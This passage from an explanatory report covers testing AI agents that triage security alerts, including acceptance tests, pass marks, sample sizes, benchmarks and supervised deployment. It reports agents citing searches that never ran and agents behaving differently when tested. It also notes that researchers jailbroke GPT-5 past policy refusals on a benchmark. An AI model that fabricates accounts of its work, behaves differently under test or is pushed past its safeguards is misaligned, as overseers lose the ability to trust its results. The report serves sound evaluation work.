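Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give these features less attention and instead study how to divide work between people and AI. Explanations may still affect performance, because the experiments being compared also differed in many other ways, and helpful explanations in some could have cancelled out harmful ones in others.

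A SOC may still have reason to keep its analysts despite the overall loss. The experiments measured outcomes such as accuracy, error and quality, and a drop in accuracy can be worthwhile if it prevents missed attacks, as in the example of the 1,000 dismissals. But the result is evidence against assuming that having a person approve an agent's verdicts will make them more accurate.

### Analysts need to learn when the agent was wrong

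In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same experiments and checked whether participants were ever told the right answers. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions that gave this feedback. Participants typically completed 30 tasks in one session, with no practice.

Participants who received explanations but no feedback performed clearly worse than the better of human or AI alone (g = −0.31). Those who received both performed better than that baseline (g = 0.30), although the uncertainty range, −0.18 to 0.48, included zero. Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations. One possible reason is that feedback helps people learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers.

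This pattern is only a correlation. None of the experiments tested the effect of feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others, and only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. The pattern still matters for SOCs because analysts get uneven feedback on their triage decisions. An analyst who escalates a harmless alert will probably hear about it from the colleague who investigates, but one who approves a wrong dismissal may never learn of the mistake because the alert leaves the queue. A SOC that rechecks a random sample of dismissals could send the results to the analysts who approved them, so that they learn when the agent's reasons are unreliable.

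### A simulation without analysts

The test of a 0.09 escalation threshold by Chowdhury and Tanvir was part of a January 2026 simulation that compared three displays on the UNSW-NB15 dataset. No analysts took part. The researchers assumed how an analyst would respond to each display and represented that behaviour with a rule:

1. An analyst who sees only the label "attack" or "harmless" escalates when the model's score is at least 0.5.
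2. An analyst who sees the uncalibrated score escalates when it is at least 0.7.
3. An analyst who sees a calibrated score, an uncertainty label and a recommendation based on costs always follows the recommendation, which is to escalate at about 0.09 or above.

The total cost in the table counts a missed attack as ten and a false alarm as one.

| Model and display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
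|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, label only | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression, uncalibrated score | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression, calibrated score and recommendation | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, label only | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, uncalibrated score | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest, calibrated score and recommendation | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

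The threshold changes along with the display, so the third display's advantage may come mostly from escalating at 0.09. The researchers say the 0.7 threshold reflects cautious behaviour in SOCs, but they present no measurements of that behaviour.

Even under these assumptions, the uncalibrated score wasn't always worse than the label alone. With the random forest, it added 109 missed attacks but removed 4,353 false alarms, so the total cost fell slightly. The assumption that analysts always follow the recommendation is also doubtful, because they might start to ignore it after thousands of false alarms.

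Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study to test their assumptions, in which 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners would triage the same alerts with all three displays. The study could show whether the third display helps people, but not whether any benefit comes from the calibration or the recommendation, because that display introduces both at once. A fourth display, with a calibrated score and no recommendation, would separate the two effects.

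### Should analysts see less?

One reason to shorten explanations is the time they take to read. At 240 words a minute, a 120-word explanation takes 30 seconds, so reading one for each of 10,000 daily alerts would take 83 hours. Reading only the explanations for the 200 alerts that an agent escalated would take 100 minutes. Analysts in a busy SOC will therefore be tempted to skip the explanations for dismissed alerts, even though the attacks that the agent missed are among them.

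Longer explanations can also tire analysts and leave less time to check the evidence. *Beyond the Black Box*, a theoretical paper on how people use AI advice, notes that research often overlooks the effort and fatigue that explanations cause. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists three persistent barriers to using explanations in SOCs: poor integration with existing tools, formats that don't match security concepts, and performance overhead during live investigations. If an explanation doesn't help analysts decide, removing it from the screen saves them time.

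Auditors who examine a breach months later need the full investigation record, even if analysts never read it. The senior staff whom Rastogi and colleagues interviewed wanted traceable, reproducible explanations because alerts can end up in compliance reports and legal cases. A two-line summary is too short for those uses, and the agent may give a different account if asked to explain itself again later.

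A SOC can meet both needs by storing that record and showing analysts a short version that they can expand. Rastogi et al. and Rajhans both recommend such layered displays. The short version must still contain enough for analysts to know when to look further, so it should include the strongest evidence against the verdict and any important search that failed, even if that makes it a line longer. If it reads "matches a scheduled backup" but leaves out a failed search of the backup server, the analyst has no reason to open the full record.

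Rajhans also suggests logging which explanations an analyst opened before acting. An auditor could then see whether the analyst looked at any evidence before approving a dismissal. Auditors would need to interpret the log carefully, because an analyst can open an explanation without reading it, and may do so more often once she knows that the SOC is logging it.

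## How can a buyer or regulator test an agent before deployment?

The best evidence about an agent comes from running it on cases with known answers before giving it the power to close alerts or isolate computers. This acceptance test has eight steps. The first is setting the pass marks, because a buyer who sets them after seeing the results can always choose marks that the agent meets.

1. Write each claim about the agent as a number.
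2. Fix the agent's version and settings.
3. Assemble labelled alerts from the buyer's own network and add staged attacks.
4. Run the agent without the power to act.
5. Score its verdicts, stated confidence and abstentions.
6. Change facts in some cases and check whether the verdicts and reasons follow.
7. Replay the searches that the agent cites.
8. Remove logs from some cases, so that the right answer is "not enough evidence".

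A regulator can follow the same steps but should pick the cases itself.

### Writing the claim as a number

Suppose a hospital group receives 500 alerts a day and wants an agent to close the harmless ones and isolate infected computers at night. The vendor calls its agent "highly accurate" and "explainable". No test result could contradict either phrase, so the hospital replaces them with pass marks. (All the hospital's figures are invented.)

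| Property | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Missed attacks | The agent dismisses fewer than 5% of attacks |
| Workload | It sends fewer than 20% of harmless alerts to analysts |
| Wrong isolations | It isolates a computer in fewer than 1% of harmless cases |
| Invented searches | Fewer than 1% of the searches it cites never ran |
| Missing evidence | It abstains in more than 90% of cases that nobody could decide |

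The workload limit is necessary because an agent can avoid missing any attacks by escalating every alert. The hospital also has to decide how to count abstentions, where the agent passes an alert to a person without a verdict. Here, abstaining on an attack doesn't count as a miss, but abstaining on a harmless alert adds to the workload.

The hospital shouldn't accept a low share of attacks among closed alerts in place of the first pass mark, because an agent that closes every alert could also achieve a low share.

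### Fixing the version and settings

The hospital records the model's exact version, the agent's instructions, the tools and log sources it can use, the limit on searches and every confidence threshold. If the vendor sends easy alerts to a cheaper model, the record should also show which model handled each alert.

These details can matter as much as the choice of model. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* tested the same models with different agent designs on its benchmark, SIABENCH. On incidents that required analyzing a computer's memory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered an average of 70% of the questions correctly when the agent took them one at a time, but only 46% when it received them all at once. GPT-5's average fell from 76% to 62%. A vendor that cites a model's published score is therefore describing a different system from the one it sells.

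GPT-5 also triggered policy errors on some SIABENCH tasks, so the researchers got it through every scenario with a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's restrictions. A commercial agent may refuse to analyse a malicious file. The hospital should leave refusals in the results and count them as abstentions.

### Assembling the cases

The hospital draws 300 alerts at random from the past few months, including alerts that its analysts closed without much investigation. Two analysts label each alert without seeing the agent's verdict, and a third settles disagreements. If the agent can search old tickets, the hospital has to hide the tickets for these alerts so that it can't look up the answers.

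If one alert in 1,000 is an attack, a random sample of 300 alerts has a 74% chance of containing none. The hospital therefore hires testers to stage attacks on a copy of its network. The testers record what they did, when and on which computers, so the labels don't depend on anyone's judgement. They should use the methods that worry the hospital most, such as stolen passwords and data theft, as well as scans that any tool would notice. They should also add harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as an administrator repairing a computer remotely.

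Details in a test case can give away the answer. SIABENCH uses incidents from public training websites, and many of these incidents have published solutions that a model could have seen in training. The researchers reworded the descriptions, removed the names of companies and users, and renamed files such as "steal.pcap" to "capture.pcap". They also rewrote leading questions. An agent asked "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" can infer that a scan took place, so they first asked whether there was any evidence of one.

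### Running the agent without power to act

The agent has permission to read logs but not to change anything. When it decides to isolate a computer, ordinary software records the decision without carrying it out. The hospital can run the agent on saved logs, which lets the hospital repeat a case exactly, or on live alerts alongside its analysts.

The hospital can test triage with saved logs alone, but to find out whether isolating a computer would have stopped an attacker, it needs a test network where the agent's actions take effect.

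A buyer or regulator should also run each case several times. SIABENCH ran two models three times on each task, using settings meant to make their output repeatable. The results still varied, and GPT-4o's varied more on harder tasks. One wrong command could change the rest of an investigation.

Running the same attack several times measures how consistent the agent's results are, but doesn't add to the sample. If the hospital runs 59 attacks five times each, it has tested 59 attacks, not 295. A SOC normally investigates an alert once, so the hospital decides in advance that only the first run counts towards the miss rate.

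### Scoring verdicts, confidence and abstention

The hospital's testers stage 124 attacks, and each contributes one alert to the main score. The results are:

| Cases | Escalated | Passed on without a verdict | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 attacks | 112 | 10 | 2 |
| 300 harmless alerts | 18 | 27 | 255 |

The agent missed two attacks, or 1.6%. It sent 45 of the 300 harmless alerts to analysts, or 15%.

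Next, the hospital checks the confidence the agent stated for the two attacks it missed. Suppose it was 97% for the first and 62% for the second. A rule that closed only alerts dismissed with at least 90% confidence would have sent the second attack to an analyst, but not the first. The hospital then calculates the calibration and discrimination measures described earlier, separately for dismissals and escalations.

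Calibration is hard to judge from a small number of verdicts. If a perfectly calibrated agent states 90% confidence for 30 verdicts, the share that is correct will typically fall within about 11 percentage points of 90%. With 300 verdicts, the margin is about three points. A vendor that reports confidence in ten bands needs hundreds of verdicts in each band to show that every band is accurate.

Attacks make up 29% of this test but perhaps 0.1% of live alerts, so the hospital must correct the stated probabilities for the base rate before using them.

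### Checking reasons, searches and missing logs

In the sixth step, the hospital runs the changed-fact test described earlier on 80 cases. It changes a specific fact named in the agent's reasons in 40 of them, and a fact that the agent treated as unimportant in the other 40.

Suppose the verdict changes in 12 of the first 40 cases, and the new reasons mention the changed fact in 9 of those 12. That is 75%, but with so few informative cases the true rate could plausibly be from 47% to 91%. A test this small can be enough for the hospital to reject an agent whose reasons usually omit the decisive fact, but the hospital would need many more cases to certify that an agent's reasons rarely omit it.

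Replaying searches is easier to automate. Software looks up each search the agent cites in the investigation record and reruns it on the saved logs. It checks that the agent ran the search, that the results match what the agent reported and that the search covered the time of the suspicious activity. An analyst then reads a sample to judge whether the results support the verdict. To test the pass mark for invented searches, the hospital picks one citation from each of 299 investigations, because citations within one investigation tend to be right or wrong together.

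In the last step, the hospital removes the evidence that would settle a case. For a suspicious upload, it might delete the backup server's log. Before the hospital tests the agent, analysts confirm that they can't decide the case from what remains. The hospital also tests the agent on the complete case, so an agent that abstains on everything can't appear to do well.

Logs can be late as well as missing. Aaron Bugal of Sophos told PCQuest that for critical systems it may be better to collect logs almost immediately than to wait 15 minutes before sending them to the SIEM. An agent that finishes its investigation in one minute would miss log entries that arrive after 15. The hospital should therefore include test cases in which the decisive entries arrive late, and check whether the agent waits, searches again or closes the alert.

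Bugal also advises checking that systems keep producing useful logs under heavy load and during malicious activity. This tests the hospital's network rather than the agent, but the agent's results depend on that network.

### How many cases are enough?

If an agent's true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance that it makes no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the tester needs enough cases to bring that chance down to 5% or less:

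(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 cases with no errors. Showing that its miss rate is below 5% takes 59 attacks with no misses. Both numbers rise if the tester allows some errors or misses.

| Errors allowed | Cases for a rate below 1% | Cases for a rate below 5% | Cases for a rate below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
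| 0 | 299 | 59 | 29 |
| 1 | 473 | 93 | 46 |
| 2 | 628 | 124 | 61 |
| 3 | 773 | 153 | 76 |

The hospital's agent missed two of 124 attacks, which is few enough to pass the test for missed attacks. It also passes the test for wrong isolations if it made none in the 300 harmless cases. For the missing-evidence test, 29 undecidable cases are enough if the agent abstains on all of them.

The smallest test takes the least work but often fails good agents. An agent that misses only 1% of attacks has a 55% chance of getting through 59 attacks without a miss, but an 87% chance of passing the test that allows two misses in 124. The hospital must choose between these tests in advance. If it adds attacks after a failure until the result looks acceptable, a poor agent has several chances to pass and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

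When a test has already produced errors, an interval shows which true rates are consistent with the result. The Wilson interval works well when errors are rare:

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Tsegai and colleagues report that AIDA missed seven of 225 attack alerts, which gives an interval of about 1.5% to 6.3%. This result doesn't establish a miss rate below 5%, even if every alert counts as an independent case.

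### Why alerts from one campaign aren't independent

In that test the alerts were far from independent. Two web scans produced 126 and 94 of the 225 attack alerts. An agent will probably escalate most of the first scan's alerts if it recognises the scan, but may dismiss most of them if it mistakes the scan for harmless traffic. The 225 alerts therefore provide much less information about other attacks than 225 independent alerts would. The harmless alerts were also clustered, with a single rule about successful mail logins producing 433 of the 1,022 in the sample.

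Statisticians estimate the loss with a formula for the effective sample size:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In this formula, m is the number of alerts from each attack and ρ is the correlation between the agent's results on alerts from the same attack. Suppose testers stage ten attacks that produce 30 alerts each. If ρ is 0, the hospital has 300 independent cases. If ρ is 0.2, the alerts are equivalent to about 44 independent cases, and if ρ is 1, to only ten. With 44 cases and no misses, the hospital could support a claim that the miss rate is below 6.6%, but not below 1%.

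It's safer to count attacks than alerts. The hospital can treat an attack as caught if the agent escalates at least one of its alerts early enough for an analyst to stop it. The share of attacks missed can be higher or lower than the share of attack alerts missed. If an agent dismisses 40% of attack alerts and each attack produces five, it would miss only about 1% of attacks if its errors were independent. If it always dismissed either all five alerts or none, it would miss 40%. The hospital should report both rates and apply its pass mark to the one it named at the start.

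Separately staged attacks can also resemble one another. If one tester uses the same tool 124 times with small changes, the hospital learns mostly about that tool. Several testers with different methods give better evidence.

### What outputs, logs and model access allow

Vendors often restrict what a buyer can see, and the restriction determines which claims the buyer can check.

| Access | What the buyer can check | What it still can't check |
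|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Misses, false alarms, calibration, abstention, stability between runs, and whether changed facts alter verdicts and reasons | Whether the agent ran the searches it describes |
| Outputs and logs | Also whether cited searches ran, what they returned, which ones failed and whether a verdict changed without new evidence | What happened inside the model |
| Outputs, logs and model | Also token probabilities, feature scores, the raw chain of thought and the effect of altering internal activity | Whether an explanation is complete |

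The hospital can run most of its test with only the first two kinds of access. It can even run the changed-fact test with outputs alone, as long as it controls the logs the agent reads. But it should insist on an investigation record written by ordinary software.

Model access is more useful to a specialist evaluator or a regulator investigating a serious failure. An evaluator with the model's weights can keep a fixed copy, run it thousands of times and examine its internal activity. None of the methods for examining that activity proves that an explanation is faithful, so an agent should still have to pass the other tests even if its vendor opens the model.

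### What public benchmarks measure

Three public benchmarks cover parts of a SOC's work, but they answer different questions from the hospital's.

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can interpret malware reports and threat intelligence, which is published information about attackers and their methods. The researchers, from Meta and the security vendor CrowdStrike, ran malware on an isolated Windows computer and recorded what it did. A language model wrote questions about the recordings, and experts checked and edited all 609 questions in the malware part. Each question can have several correct options, and a model scores only if it selects all of them and no others.

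Under that rule, a model that selects three of a question's four correct options scores zero, the same as a model that selects none. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes a second measure, the Jaccard score, which divides the number of correctly chosen options by the number that appear in either the model's answer or the answer key. The answer with three correct options would score 0.75. In the 2025 results, models got 23–34% of the malware questions exactly right, and 43–53% of the threat-intelligence questions when they read the reports as images. Every file in the malware part is malicious, so the scores don't measure false alarms on ordinary software.

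*ExCyTIn-Bench* is closer to an investigation. To build it, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) staged eight attacks on a fictional company in Microsoft's cloud and collected 57 tables of logs. An agent starts with one alert and searches the tables to answer a question, such as which account an attacker used. The test set has 589 questions.

A correct answer earns 1 point. An agent that answers incorrectly can still earn partial credit for the intermediate findings it mentions, with 0.4 for the one just before the answer, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on. An agent that mentions both of these but gets the answer wrong scores 0.56. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, 0.606, but this includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of questions answered correctly. An agent can also earn partial credit for finding relevant evidence and still give reasons that didn't drive its answer.

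The 589 questions also cover only eight attacks, which makes the overall score less precise than the number of questions would suggest. Claude Opus 4.5's average reward ranged from 0.49 on one attack to 0.83 on another. If the questions were independent, the margin of error on its overall score would be at most about 0.04. Treating the eight attacks as the sample gives a margin of about 0.11.

SIABENCH has 25 incidents with 229 questions in total, and a separate set of 135 alerts, of which 55 are attacks and 80 are false alarms. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 82% of the questions correctly in an average incident but got every question right in only eight of the 25, so a high average score doesn't mean that an agent handles most incidents without error.

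GPT-5 judged 98% of the alerts correctly in one set and 97% in the other. The second set contained only five attacks, so the 97% mostly reflects its success with harmless alerts. GPT-5 missed one of the five attacks, and the interval for its miss rate runs from about 4% to 62%.

| Benchmark | Task | What earns points | Confidence scored? | Explanations scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSOCEval | Multiple-choice questions about reports | The exact set of correct options | No | No |
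| ExCyTIn-Bench | Finding answers in logs | The answer, with part credit for intermediate findings | No | No |
| SIABENCH | Incident questions and alert triage | Correct answers and verdicts | No | No |

A buyer can use these scores to rule out a weak model before paying for a full test. The scores can't replace the full test, because a high-scoring agent could still be badly calibrated or give false reasons. The models in the published results are also older than many that vendors now use.

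### The blueprint built for the UK's Dstl

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) carries out research for the UK's Ministry of Defence. Its Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme develops agents that defend military networks and platforms such as ships. The programme separates development from evaluation. Frazer-Nash Consultancy leads the work on the agents, and QinetiQ, a defence company, leads the work on the test environments and the evaluation.

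In April 2025, QinetiQ published a summary of the test and evaluation blueprint it developed for Dstl. The process has six phases and runs in cycles, in which evaluators identify risks, gather evidence about them and refine the tests. In a demonstration, three companies trained agents in a simulation called PrimAITE. QinetiQ then evaluated the best agent in PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment. Both environments represented a military communications network with ordinary users and two types of attacker.

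QinetiQ scored the agents by whether the network's users could still meet their objectives. It made several comparisons that a hospital could also use. The percentages below are invented and stand for the share of clinical messages that arrive on time.

| Condition | No agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98% | 93% |
| Attack | 60% | 90% |

During an attack, the agent raises delivery by 30 percentage points. At other times it lowers it by five, perhaps by isolating healthy computers. If q is the share of time under attack, the agent improves average delivery only if 30q is greater than 5(1 − q), which means more than one seventh of the time. A hospital that is rarely under attack would do better without this agent, or with one that acts only on stronger evidence. A test made up entirely of attacks would miss this problem. (The calculation treats every late message alike,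 so a hospital that fears one catastrophic attack would need to give attacks more weight.)

QinetiQ also built tools to interpret the agents' behaviour and examined how their performance changed between the two environments. The changes came partly from how engineers had configured the environments, and QinetiQ concluded that more varied training could make agents more robust. A buyer should therefore be wary of results from the simulator in which a vendor trained its agent.

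QinetiQ's summary gives no pass marks and doesn't list the six phases. It describes acceptance frameworks, which would set the standard an agent must meet, as future work. The blueprint is a good model for independent testing, but a buyer can't yet ask for a certificate based on it.

### Standards, certificates and laboratories

No public scheme appears to certify a security agent's miss rate, calibration or faithfulness. An assessor can check an agent against IEEE 7001's transparency levels, but those mostly concern which explanations are available. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, auditors can certify how an organisation manages its AI systems. A certified vendor could still sell an agent that dismisses half of all attacks, because the standard sets no limit on miss rates.

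Independent testing is more mature for ordinary security products than for agents. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, has staged attacks against commercial products and published what the products detected. A laboratory could extend these tests to agents by adding harmless alerts, recording the agents' stated confidence and removing logs from some cases. Until one does, a buyer who wants an independent result has to commission a test.

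### What to put in the contract

A test result describes one version of an agent on one set of cases, so the contract has to cover what happens afterwards. The hospital could require the vendor to:

- disclose the model, version and settings, how the agent produces its confidence figures, and any cases that the vendor left out of its own results;
- provide the full investigation record in a form that the hospital can search and keep;
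- give notice before changing the model, instructions, tools or thresholds, and keep the old version available until the new one has passed the agreed tests;
- accept a period of supervised use, with the right to withdraw the agent's powers or end the contract if it fails a pass mark.

Retesting can take less work than the first test because the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same cases and look only at the differences. Suppose the two versions disagree about 12 attacks, and the new version is wrong about ten of them. If neither version were better, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The hospital should withhold some cases from the vendor and regularly replace old ones. Otherwise the vendor may, even unintentionally, tune the agent to pass the test.

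During supervised use, analysts approve the agent's actions and recheck a random sample of the alerts it wants to close. Bugal told PCQuest that the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing an agent's decisions. However, the number of attacks matters more than the number of days. In 90 days the hospital would receive 45,000 alerts, about 45 of them from attacks. Even if the hospital identified all 45, the attacks were independent and the agent missed none, the result would support only the claim that the miss rate is below 6.4%. The hospital should continue to stage attacks during supervised use and end this period when it has enough cases.

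The hospital can also extend the agent's powers gradually. An agent that has passed its tests on phishing alerts might close those alerts without approval, while analysts still approve its verdicts on suspicious logins. Bugal recommends that a person be able to review, interrupt or redirect any action that could disrupt essential systems. The hospital should keep that ability after the supervised period ends.

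### Cost, secrecy and agents that behave differently when tested

Most of the cost of a test is paying people to label alerts. At the 75 minutes per investigation reported in the survey described earlier, labelling 300 alerts would take one analyst 375 hours, and having a second analyst label them all too would double that. Running the agent costs much less. At AIDA's price of about 11 cents per alert, five runs of all 424 cases would cost about $233. Many harmless alerts take less than 75 minutes to label, but a small organisation may still be unable to afford the test.

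The hospital can reduce the cost by stopping the test as soon as the agent fails. If the test allows two misses in 124 attacks, it can stop at the third miss. An agent that dismisses 40% of attacks would miss its third after seven or eight attacks on average. Similar hospitals could also share staged attacks and split the cost of an evaluator, though each would still need alerts from its own network. If even that is too expensive, the hospital can limit the agent to suggesting which alerts analysts should read first, which requires less evidence than letting it close alerts.

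A vendor may have good reasons to keep its model and instructions secret, and it can do so and still allow the main test, which needs neither. The hospital's logs contain information about staff and patients, so it may want to run the agent on its own systems or use an evaluator bound by confidentiality. If the vendor refuses to provide even a record of the agent's searches, the hospital has to trust the agent's account of its own work.

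It's harder to rule out that an agent behaves differently when tested. A language model may detect signs that a case is artificial, such as a fictional company name or a computer with no ordinary activity, and investigate the case more thoroughly. A vendor could cause the same problem by giving trial customers a more expensive model or a higher limit on searches.

The hospital can make this less likely by using realistic names and mixing staged attacks into live alerts without telling the vendor when. It can also compare the agent's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in daily use. If the agent averaged five searches before dismissing a test alert but averages only two before dismissing similar live ones, the test results no longer describe its behaviour. Matching averages would be reassuring, but the agent could still treat a few kinds of case differently. The hospital therefore needs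 to keep staging unannounced attacks for as long as the agent can act alone.
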